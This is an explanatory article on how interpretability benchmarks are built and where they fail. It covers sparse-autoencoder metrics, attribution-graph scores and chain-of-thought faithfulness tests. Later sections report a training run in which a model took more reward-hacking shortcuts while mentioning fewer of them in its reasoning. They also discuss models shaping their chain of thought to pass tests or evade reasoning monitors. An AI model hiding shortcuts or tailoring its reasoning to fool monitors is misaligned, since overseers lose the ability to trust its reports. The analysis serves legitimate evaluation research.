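Each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is on the current word (most a's are zero), b is a constant, and ε is the error term. The encoder is the half of the SAE that computes the a's, and the decoder is the list of directions. Including ε makes the sum exactly equal to x, so replacing x with the sum doesn't change the model's behavior.

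Attribution patching then scores each feature and the error term by multiplying its change in value between the two prompts by the slope of the logit difference. When there is no counterfactual prompt, Marks and colleagues compare the feature's value with zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) also uses zero.

Suppose an SAE has a feature for "John is the giver". Its value is 3 on the apple sentence and 0 on the counterfactual, and the slope is 0.6, so its credit is (3 − 0) × 0.6 = 1.8. A feature for gifts has the same value on both prompts, so its credit is 0. If the error term's credit is 0.7, the total is 2.5.

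That total is the same for every SAE, because the features and the error term always add up to x, so their credits add up to the credit for x as a whole. The SAE only determines how that credit is divided. An SAE with no feature for the giver would leave most of the 2.5 in the error term.

A score for this kind of explanation therefore depends on both the SAE's dictionary of features and the rule that assigns credit. A poor score might mean that the dictionary has no feature for the giver, or that the feature exists but attribution patching misestimated its effect, as it does where the slope is flat.

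### What SAEBench measures

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without any attribution rule. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and evaluated them with eight metrics. Several of these metrics rely on a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations or an SAE's features.

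- **Loss recovered** measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term, replaces the real activations. If the model's loss is 2 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros, the score is (12 − 2.5) / (12 − 2) = 0.95.
- **Automated interpretability** has a language model describe what a feature responds to, then checks whether the description predicts which new texts activate it.
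- **Sparse probing** picks the one, two or five features most associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately a probe can detect the concept from those alone.
- **RAVEL** swaps feature values between two entities. A good SAE lets researchers make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.
- **Feature absorption** looks for features with odd gaps. A feature for words starting with S might stay silent on a few such words because more specific features have taken them over.
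- **Unlearning** forces features linked to dangerous biology to negative values and checks whether the model loses that knowledge but keeps the rest.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a probe that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender. It sets the features most linked to gender to zero and measures how much better the probe then recognises professions.
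- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of several classes, sets the features most important to one class to zero, and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.

SCR and TPP come in several versions. "TPP top-50", for example, sets 50 features to zero.

In SAEBench, only loss recovered, RAVEL and unlearning change the language model's activations and measure the effect on its output. SCR and TPP also intervene, but they measure the effect on a probe. A feature could therefore score well on them, or on sparse probing and automated interpretability, even if the model never uses it. Much of SAEBench tests whether features line up with concepts people recognise, a weaker property than faithfulness.

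Karvonen and colleagues also treat the error term inconsistently across the benchmark. They typically add it back after changing the features for SCR and TPP, but leave it out for RAVEL because adding it often lowered the score by about 0.02.

The main finding was that better reconstruction did not reliably mean better scores on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary nested inside larger ones, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other SAEs but led on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at the usual levels of sparsity. (MAttr shares the name but is a different technique.) The Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents professions and demographic groups less clearly.

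SAEBench results are available in an interactive browser. Karvonen and colleagues argue against combining the metrics into one score because any choice of weights would be arbitrary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* now calls SAEBench the standard benchmark for SAEs, so developers have good reason to tune to it.

### How small a difference can the metrics detect?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, checked whether the metrics can tell one sparse autoencoder from another. The audit covers sparse probing, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability, RAVEL and sae-probes, but not unlearning or absorption. Sae-probes is a later addition that repeats sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five.

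In the simplest check, Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the runs is noise from the evaluation. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs that researchers evaluate once each is

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s.

The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence when s is estimated from only five runs.

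| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

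If two SAEs differ by 0.02 on sae-probes, the gap is 2.5 times the smallest reliable difference, so one really does score higher. On TPP top-50, the same gap is a quarter of the smallest reliable difference, so a second run could easily reverse the order. This SAE's TPP score of 0.094 is barely distinguishable from zero.

Repeated evaluations help, but not enough in this example. By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs of each SAE lowers the threshold for TPP top-50 to about 0.03, which is still more than 0.02. (The paper's own rounded figure for five runs is lower, but it doesn't follow from the formula.)

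These thresholds only cover noise from evaluating a finished SAE. Anyone claiming that one design is better than another also has to consider that retraining the same design gives a different SAE. The evaluation noise also varies between SAEs by up to about a factor of two, so Chanin presents the figures as a rule of thumb.

### What happens during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two used an ordinary design called BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs. Most scores rose with training, but SCR and TPP at top-500 fell, so ranking by those two scores would put a barely trained SAE above a fully trained one. For all four SAEs, TPP rose when the test removed ten features or fewer and fell when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at top-10.

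A falling score doesn't prove that a metric is broken, because longer training might spread a concept over more features, making it harder to remove with a fixed number of them. But developers would still be unwise to use a score that generally falls as the SAE learns.

The spread in reconstruction error across these four quite different SAEs was 14 times as large as the jitter between checkpoints. The same ratio was five to seven for sae-probes and about two for automated interpretability.

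Developers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. Chanin therefore trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested sizes sampled at each training step, using three random seeds for each version. For each of 34 scores, Chanin split the variation into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and fluctuation during training. Only seven scores carried a clear signal, meaning that differences between versions made up more than 20% of the variation. In simulations with pure noise, scores passed that threshold less than once in a thousand trials.

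Four of those seven scores measure reconstruction or the share of features in use. The other three are two versions of sae-probes and RAVEL's combined score. SCR and TPP are not among the seven at any setting.

For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, the three seeds produced three different winners. A developer who trained each version once and reported SCR top-10 would have announced a winner that depended on the seed. Still, nine is fewer than the 13 or so expected if winners were chosen at random, which would give three different winners about 38% of the time. Chanin treats the count as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

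The four versions may also be about equally good, in which case a good metric should give them similar scores. Reconstruction error ranked them in the same order for every seed, so they do differ, but not necessarily in the quality of their features. This test shows that SAEBench can't guide most choices between SAEs this similar. Testing whether a metric measures the right thing requires SAEs whose quality is already known.

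### Synthetic data with a known dictionary

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 features, on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Chanin then measured each SAE's true quality by pairing its features with the known directions and averaging how closely the pairs align. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and this measure. Sparse probing uses 1, 4 or 16 features, while SCR and TPP remove 10, 100 or 500.

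| Metric | Fewest features | Middle setting | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, combined concepts | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Sparse probing scores track true SAE quality reasonably well. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) at top-500 mostly ranks better SAEs lower. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the real directions, and its SCR score at top-10 was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

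The evidence against TPP and SCR is stronger at some settings than others. SCR's correlation of 0.65 at top-10 is as good as some sparse probing results, but on other versions of the synthetic data it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, with only five trained SAEs in each. TPP does better when it removes more features, but its score fell at those settings during training on a real model. Chanin advises against using either metric. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so the synthetic test can't show whether they measure the right thing.

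One of the audit's controls counts against the metric Chanin favours. Chanin shuffled a real SAE's decoder, so each feature was active on the same words but had another feature's direction. The shuffled SAE's sae-probes score stayed at 0.881 and its automated interpretability score at 0.790, because neither metric uses the decoder. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and its SCR top-10 score from 0.208 to about zero.

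A feature affects the rest of the model through its decoder direction, so attribution with a shuffled decoder would credit the wrong features. A developer who relied on sae-probes, the most reliable metric in the audit, would not notice the error.

### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with ones that could learn only part of what an SAE normally learns. They built three kinds:

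- **Frozen decoder**: the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only when each feature is active.
- **Frozen encoder**: a random projection determines which texts activate each feature. Training adjusts the directions and the activation thresholds.
- **Soft-frozen decoder**: the directions start out random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or above, an angle of at most about 37 degrees.

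If the metrics measured whether an SAE had found a model's real features, ordinary SAEs should clearly beat all three. The results are averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs in the middle of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 feature | Sparse probing, 5 features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
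| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison matches fully trained SAEs on everything, so their conclusion that the baselines match is a little generous. The headline comparison uses the frozen decoder's score for sparse probing (0.69) and the soft-frozen decoder's score for RAVEL (0.73). The frozen decoder is far behind on RAVEL, and the soft-frozen decoder is behind on probing.

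The paper's significance tests support the same conclusion. Across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the fully trained SAE was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Some of those wins were easy because one baseline had failed to train at all. Against the soft-frozen decoder alone, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in two of six comparisons on sparse probing and in none on RAVEL. However, the tests used only three seeds, so they could easily miss a real difference.

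RAVEL scores barely differ between SAEs in some of these settings. In the later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE, including the partly random ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Even in the middle layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.049 across the three seeds, compared with 0.001 when Chanin evaluated one finished SAE repeatedly. A gap between two SAEs can therefore be far larger than the smallest reliable difference and still be weak evidence about which design is better.

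The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has almost no chance of lying within the allowed angle of any particular real feature. But a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. It can therefore learn a good deal about a real feature, though it can't match it exactly. Most of the performance remained when they tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31. The RAVEL score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the sparse probing score from 0.66 to 0.64.

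### What equal scores leave open

People who work on SAEs can fairly reply that similar scores on weak metrics don't show that the dictionaries are equally good. A fully trained SAE might contain many more real features than a partly random one without the metrics detecting the difference. Korznikov and colleagues accept this, and call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

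Their own synthetic experiment supports the reply. They generated activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained SAEs of four designs on them. The SAEs learned very different dictionaries, with TopK recovering 43% of the real features and the other three recovering 7% to 9%, but all four had an explained variance of about 0.71.

A fully trained TopK SAE did not clearly outperform its frozen baselines on the real model. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup. That may be right, but the evidence comes from the same metrics that they argue can't detect good features.

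The reply is a reason not to dismiss SAEs, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them. A developer who reports 0.72 on sparse probing as evidence of real features has to explain why a dictionary of random directions gets 0.69. Shuffling the decoder and freezing it are easy ways to find out what a score depends on, and SAEBench could report such controls next to every entry.

### Scores for attribution graphs

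SAE-like features also appear in attribution graphs, which trace how a model got from one prompt to its answer. The graphs usually rely on transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. Researchers build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for parts of the original, then draw a graph whose nodes are words, features and error terms.

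Two common scores are the replacement score and the completeness score. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) gives the definitions used by Neuronpedia, the website that also hosts SAEBench's results. The replacement score is the share of the input words' influence on the answer that flows through the chosen features. The completeness score is the share of the connections into the graph's nodes that come from those features, weighted by how much each connection matters to the answer.

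The replacement score is much stricter than completeness. Suppose 80% of the input to every node comes from features and 20% from error terms. Completeness is then 0.8. If the path from the words to the answer has four steps, only 0.8⁴ of the influence avoids every error term, so the replacement score is 0.41. With two steps it would be 0.64. A transcoder that skips steps can therefore raise the score even if its individual connections are no more complete, and its shorter path might not be the one the model takes.

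Both scores describe the replacement model. Researchers have to change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph's predictions to find out whether it works the same way. Anything that shrinks the error terms also raises the scores, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly well with directions close to random. They did not test transcoders, so it is unknown how well a graph made from partly random transcoders would score.

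No public leaderboard seems to compare attribution graphs on a fixed set of models and prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a different measure, how often its replacement models predict the same next token as the originals. For its smallest model, this was 98.7% of the time on its own prompts, 50 for each stage of the task it studies. Neither paper's results can be converted into the other's, so we can't tell which set of transcoders gives more faithful graphs.

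## Can the faithfulness of chain of thought be put on a leaderboard?

Researchers can replace an SAE or a circuit without changing the language model it describes, but a chain of thought is generated by the model itself. Improving it requires retraining the model or changing the prompt, and either may also change how the model reaches its answer. MIB's rule that models stay frozen therefore doesn't carry over. If one model scores higher than another, its reasoning may describe its computation more accurately, or its computation may be easier to describe.

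The difficulty goes away when one model explains another. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain the decisions of three game-playing programs. An evaluator model turned each explanation into five predictions, such as what the program would do with different items in its inventory. The score was the share of predictions that came true when the team ran the program. The strongest existing method scored 0.20 on 41 scenarios. A new method, which checks its claims against the program before giving its explanation, scored 0.46. The programs were the same throughout, so they can't account for the gain. Kim and colleagues point out that because the predictions come from the explanation itself, an explanation that makes only simple claims may be tested on easier predictions.

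Researchers who study chain of thought have instead ranked the models, the faithfulness tests, and the detectors that try to spot unfaithful reasoning.

### The main tests on one question

Suppose a model gets this question: "A shop sells pens at three for £2. How much do 12 pens cost? (A) £6 (B) £8 (C) £9". It writes "12 pens make 4 packs. Each pack costs £2, so the total is £8" and answers B.

| Test | What the researcher does | Result that counts as unfaithful |
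|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning after "4 packs" and asks for the answer | The model still answers B |
| Adding mistakes | Changes "4 packs" to "3 packs" and lets the model continue | The model still answers B |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The model still answers B |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning | The answer changes |
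| Planted hint | Adds "A professor thinks the answer is C" to the question | The model switches to C and doesn't mention the professor |
| Counterfactual edit | Inserts a word, as in "A busy shop sells pens" | The answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention "busy" |
| CC-SHAP | Uses SHAP to credit each word of the question, once for the answer and once for the explanation | The two sets of credits differ |

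These tests measure different properties. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess et al., 2025) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes how the model decided. Early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens test causal faithfulness. Most current models can work out the price of 12 pens without writing anything down, so they would answer B however the text was changed. They would fail all three tests even if the written steps matched what they did internally. A model that noticed and corrected the planted mistake would also fail the test that adds mistakes.

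The planted hint and the counterfactual edit test explanatory faithfulness only when the change affects the answer, so a researcher can't score a model on a hint it ignores. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the result also depends on the details of the hint. Leaderboard organisers would have to fix these details and decide whether a mention of the hint counts in the model's thinking, in its final answer or in either.

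### Which tests recognise a faithful explanation?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, ranked seven tests by how well they tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The seven are those in the table, with simulatability in place of the planted hint. To get explanations of known quality, they altered what a model believes:

1. Start with a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
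2. Make two versions of a language model, one told that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer.
3. Both versions should now answer "no", but for different reasons.
4. Take the first version and two explanations written in advance. "She is a researcher" is faithful to this version, and "she is a lawyer" is not.
5. Check whether the test gives the faithful explanation a higher score.

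Diagnosticity is the share of pairs that a test ranks correctly:

diagnosticity = (pairs where the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs).

A test that does no better than chance should score about 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava used two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and four tasks: fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions. In the counting task, for example, they told a model that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture. The list "countertop, grape, kiwifruit" then still contains two fruits, but they are now the countertop and the kiwifruit.

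Each test has eight results, one for each combination of model and task:

| Test | Lowest | Highest | Results above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.51 | 0.61 | 8 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, on chain of thought | 0.32 | 0.94 | 6 of 8 |
| CC-SHAP, on explanations after the answer | 0.35 | 0.90 | 5 of 8 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.41 | 0.60 | 4 of 8 |
| Filler tokens | 0.27 | 0.82 | 4 of 8 |
| Early answering | 0.29 | 0.75 | 2 of 8 |
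| Simulatability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 of 8 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 | 0 | 0 of 8 |

Zaman and Srivastava write that no test beats 0.5 in every combination. Their figures show that paraphrasing does, though its lead is statistically significant in only five of the eight. Paraphrasing still ranks the wrong explanation first, or ties the two, about 45% of the time. The other tests are erratic. For example, replacing the reasoning with dots picked out the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs for Qwen but 28% for Gemma, so a developer who tried it on one model would learn little about how it works on the other. Across Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, scores rose with model size for some tests and tasks and fell for others.

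The zeros at the bottom are weaker evidence against those tests than they seem. Simulatability and counterfactual edits give yes/no results, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. A yes/no test that answers at random gets a pair right only when it passes the faithful explanation and fails the other one, which happens 25% of the time. A test that passes nearly everything scores close to zero. Counterfactual edits probably tie on every pair because neither explanation was written with the inserted word in mind. When Zaman and Srivastava converted the filler-token test to yes/no results, its score on Qwen's fact-checking pairs fell from 0.82 to 0.01. This is a good argument for tests with graded scores, but it doesn't show that yes/no tests rate unfaithful explanations as more faithful.

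The answer key also depends on whether the model took in its new beliefs. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by measuring how surprising the two explanations were to each model, expecting the faithful one to be less surprising. The faithful explanation was less surprising in nearly all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs, where the altered facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. The labels on the analogy task may therefore be wrong, and that task produced both the lowest and highest CC-SHAP scores on chain of thought, 0.32 and 0.94. On the other three tasks, its scores were between 0.49 and 0.60.

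### Explanations that mention everything

The counterfactual edit has a more basic problem than weak results. Its score is

score = (inserted words that changed the answer and appear in the explanation) / (inserted words that changed the answer).

A model can get full marks on some faithfulness tests by copying the whole question into its explanation. Siegel and colleagues generalize this by calling a test α-gameable if some model can score α on it even though the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words that affected its answers.

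The counterfactual test is 1-gameable because a model can repeat the full question in every explanation. Every inserted word then appears in the explanation, so the top and bottom of the fraction are equal and the score is 1. But the explanation mentions every inserted word whether or not it changed the answer, so a reader can't tell which words mattered. This works on any dataset, because the argument doesn't depend on the questions. A model could also raise its score by accident, because long reasoning often restates the question before answering it.

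Siegel and colleagues' repairs also use the insertions that didn't change the answer. The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), from earlier work by the same four researchers, measures the correlation between how much an insertion shifts the model's predicted probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. A simpler version, the phi-CCT, uses only whether the answer changed, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. If mentions are unrelated to impact, the correlation is zero on average, so an empty explanation gets no credit.

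F-AUROC, the third repair, treats the explanation as a classifier of which words mattered. It compares the share of impactful words that the explanation mentions with the share of harmless words it mentions. When the two shares are equal, the score is 0.5, the lowest possible. Researchers can also ask the model for both concise and comprehensive explanations and combine the results, so that its preference for long or short explanations affects the score less.

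Here is an invented case with 100 insertions, ten of which changed the answer:

| Model | Impactful words mentioned | Harmless words mentioned | Original test | Phi-CCT | F-AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole question | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 1 | Undefined | 0.5 |
| Mentions half the words at random | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mostly mentions the words that mattered | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

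The original test ranks the copying model first. The phi-CCT can't score that model, because a correlation is undefined when there is no variation in what the explanations mention. A leaderboard would therefore need a rule for such entries.

The phi-CCT also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how often insertions change the model's answer. Suppose 50 of the 100 insertions had changed the answer, and the model in the last row still mentioned 80% of the impactful words and 10% of the harmless ones. Its phi-CCT would rise from 0.56 to 0.70, although its explanations were no better. Its F-AUROC would stay at 0.85. This matters because random insertions rarely change a model's answer, and how often they do depends on the model and the dataset.

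Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Across all settings, the phi-CCT explained 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original test explained 9%. A leaderboard based on the original test would therefore order the models very differently. On every metric, larger and more capable models were more faithful.

The repairs remove the reward for empty explanations, but a model could still score well by guessing which words mattered. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, inserting "exultantly" into a sentence about a teacher and her class changed the model's answer, and the explanation mentioned the word, as most readers would have. In another, adding "greyish" to a description of a building moved the model from 99.8% confidence in one answer to 93.8% confidence in a different one, and the explanation left the word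 out. A model that always mentioned striking words would get only the first case right, but it might still earn a positive correlation without reporting anything about its own computation. Hsia and colleagues' word-count method got past EVAL-X in a similar way.

### Benchmarks with labelled reasoning

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning in individual answers. It contains 1,183 chains of thought from four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on questions about logic, general facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled 389 of them unfaithful, most often for skipping a step (24% of cases) or giving a one-sided explanation (20%).

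Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods, including the tests that cut, corrupt or reword the reasoning. They compared them by F1, which combines how many of the unfaithful cases a method finds with how many of its accusations are right. The best method overall, Faithful-Judge, asks a stronger language model to read the reasoning and decide. It came first in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and subject, with these F1 scores:

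| Model that wrote the reasoning | Logic | Facts | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2 | 52.6 | 54.5 | 50.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 42.5 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful reasoning, which is harder to detect. That may be true, but F1 also falls when unfaithful cases are rarer. A judge that catches 80% of unfaithful cases and wrongly accuses 10% of faithful ones has an F1 of 82 if 40 cases in 100 are unfaithful, but 59 if only 10 are. Random guessing scored 37.4 on Llama's mathematics and 13.6 on Gemini's, which suggests that Gemini had fewer unfaithful cases to find. This difference probably explains part of the drop in the table.

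The labels are a bigger concern. Nobody could observe the reasoning inside the model, so the experts read only the text, looking for signs such as gaps and contradictions. After they discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle, their agreement was very high (between 81 and 97, where 100 is perfect). This shows that they read the text in the same way, but they could still be wrong about the model. For example, a gap in the text may reflect a step that the model also skipped internally. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep this kind of human judgement out of faithfulness tests.

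The labels may also favour Faithful-Judge, which uses the same evidence as the experts did, over tests that intervene on the model. The test that adds mistakes to the reasoning scored 66.7 on Llama's mathematics but only 15.4 on GPT-4o-mini's biology. Shen and colleagues explain such drops by noting that a corrupted step often has little effect on the answer to a factual question. The test may also measure something different from what the experts counted as unfaithful. Shen and colleagues plan to check their labels against evidence from inside the models. Until someone does, a high F1 mainly shows that a detector's judgements match those of the two experts.

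Ranking models by these labels would partly rank them by accuracy, because 23% of correct answers came with unfaithful reasoning, compared with 52% of wrong ones. But on the mathematics questions, Qwen was right more often than Llama (88.6% against 75.3%), and its reasoning was still unfaithful slightly more often (26% against 22%).

### When training reaches the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described what happened when a training penalty affected a model's reasoning text. As Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report, a penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's solutions but accidentally reached its written reasoning too. A shortcut here means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent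 Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, mentioning 89 and leaving out 11. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, it took 126 by the end, mentioning 80 and leaving out 46. The number left out roughly quadrupled, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The 61% figure is much larger because it measures how often words related to shortcuts appeared, and the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

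The model would have seemed much improved if judged by how rarely it wrote about cheating. But the share of its shortcuts that it mentioned fell from 89% to 64%. Hint tests measure the same share for hints. A faithfulness score based on this share would have caught the problem, but only because Google could look for shortcuts in the solutions without relying on the reasoning.

A comparison run suggests that the penalty was responsible. When the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and because signs of shortcuts are an indirect measure.

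The penalty in this run discouraged the model from mentioning shortcuts, whereas a developer training for a higher faithfulness score on the planted-hint test would reward it for mentioning hints. The model would then probably fail in the opposite way, by mentioning every possible influence whether or not it made a difference. In either case, training can change what the model writes without changing how it behaves.

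According to a report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, or using the monitors' verdicts as a training signal. A company that applied the same policy to faithfulness tests could not train its models to score higher on a chain-of-thought leaderboard. It could still train several models and release the one with the best score, which would put weaker pressure on the chain of thought. Mowshowitz suspects that indirect pressure is one reason monitoring has become harder. Goodhart's law is therefore a more serious threat here than on MIB, where tuning a circuit method doesn't change the language model.

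### What developers publish

No public leaderboard compares the leading companies' models on a common set of chain-of-thought tests. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI report faithfulness evaluations but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include them in its safety reports. None of the three publishes a full set of tests.

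Davies and Bearman argue that a full set of tests is necessary because a chain of thought can be unfaithful in three ways. A model may write a justification for an answer it has already reached, which tests like the planted hint can detect. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't describe that computation, which corrupting the reasoning is meant to reveal. Or its choice of words may carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the reasoning should make its answers worse. A model could do well on one test and badly on another, so they recommend publishing separate scores instead of a single number. They also want scores from before and after the later stages of training, to show whether that training made the reasoning less faithful.

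Models' growing control over their own reasoning makes any of these scores harder to trust. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can deliberately shape its chain of thought to a "substantially higher" degree than its predecessors. Davies and Bearman note that a model with this ability may not use it, but a model that recognised a test could write the reasoning that the test rewards. Such abilities can also go unnoticed. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

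It may be easier to build a leaderboard for monitorability, which means how well someone who reads the reasoning can catch a model misbehaving. Faithfulness tests lack an answer key, but evaluators can set up tasks in which they know whether the model did something harmful. Developers already report a measure of this kind:

uplift = (share of harmful acts caught with the reasoning) − (share caught from the model's actions alone).

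If a monitor catches 85% of harmful acts when it sees the reasoning and 60% when it sees only the actions, the uplift is 25 points. The companies use different tasks and monitors, so their published figures still can't be compared. A high uplift is also weak evidence of faithfulness in general. A model might write "I'll delete the logs" before deleting them, which makes the act easy to catch, but leave out its reason. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also distinguishes the two.

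Davies and Bearman don't prescribe particular tests, partly to leave less room for gaming and partly so that developers can adopt better ones. This makes it harder to compare companies, which is the main purpose of a leaderboard. Outsiders also need the raw reasoning to check a company's scores, and Davies and Bearman want companies to give it to qualified evaluators. Some tests don't need the raw reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured whether 18 frontier models' explanations helped another model predict their answers, and Davies and Bearman cite it as a possible way to compare models from different companies.

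## What does a hidden test set protect against?

When a company tries several models on a chain-of-thought test and releases the one that scores best, that model's score is partly luck. The same is true when a team tries many versions of an explanation method on MIB. MIB's organisers limit this by scoring entries on private test splits. The protection is weaker when a split is small, or when entrants repeatedly use their scores on it to choose their next entry.

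### How entrants can overfit data they never see

An entry's true score is the average it would get on unlimited examples of the same kind. Its score on a test set differs from that by some amount of luck. If all k entries exist before anyone sees a score, and each of the n examples counts for between 0 and 1, a standard bound limits the luck:

P(any score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

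With 20 entries and 1,000 examples, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 0.058 of its true value. With 1,000 entries, the margin grows only to 0.073.

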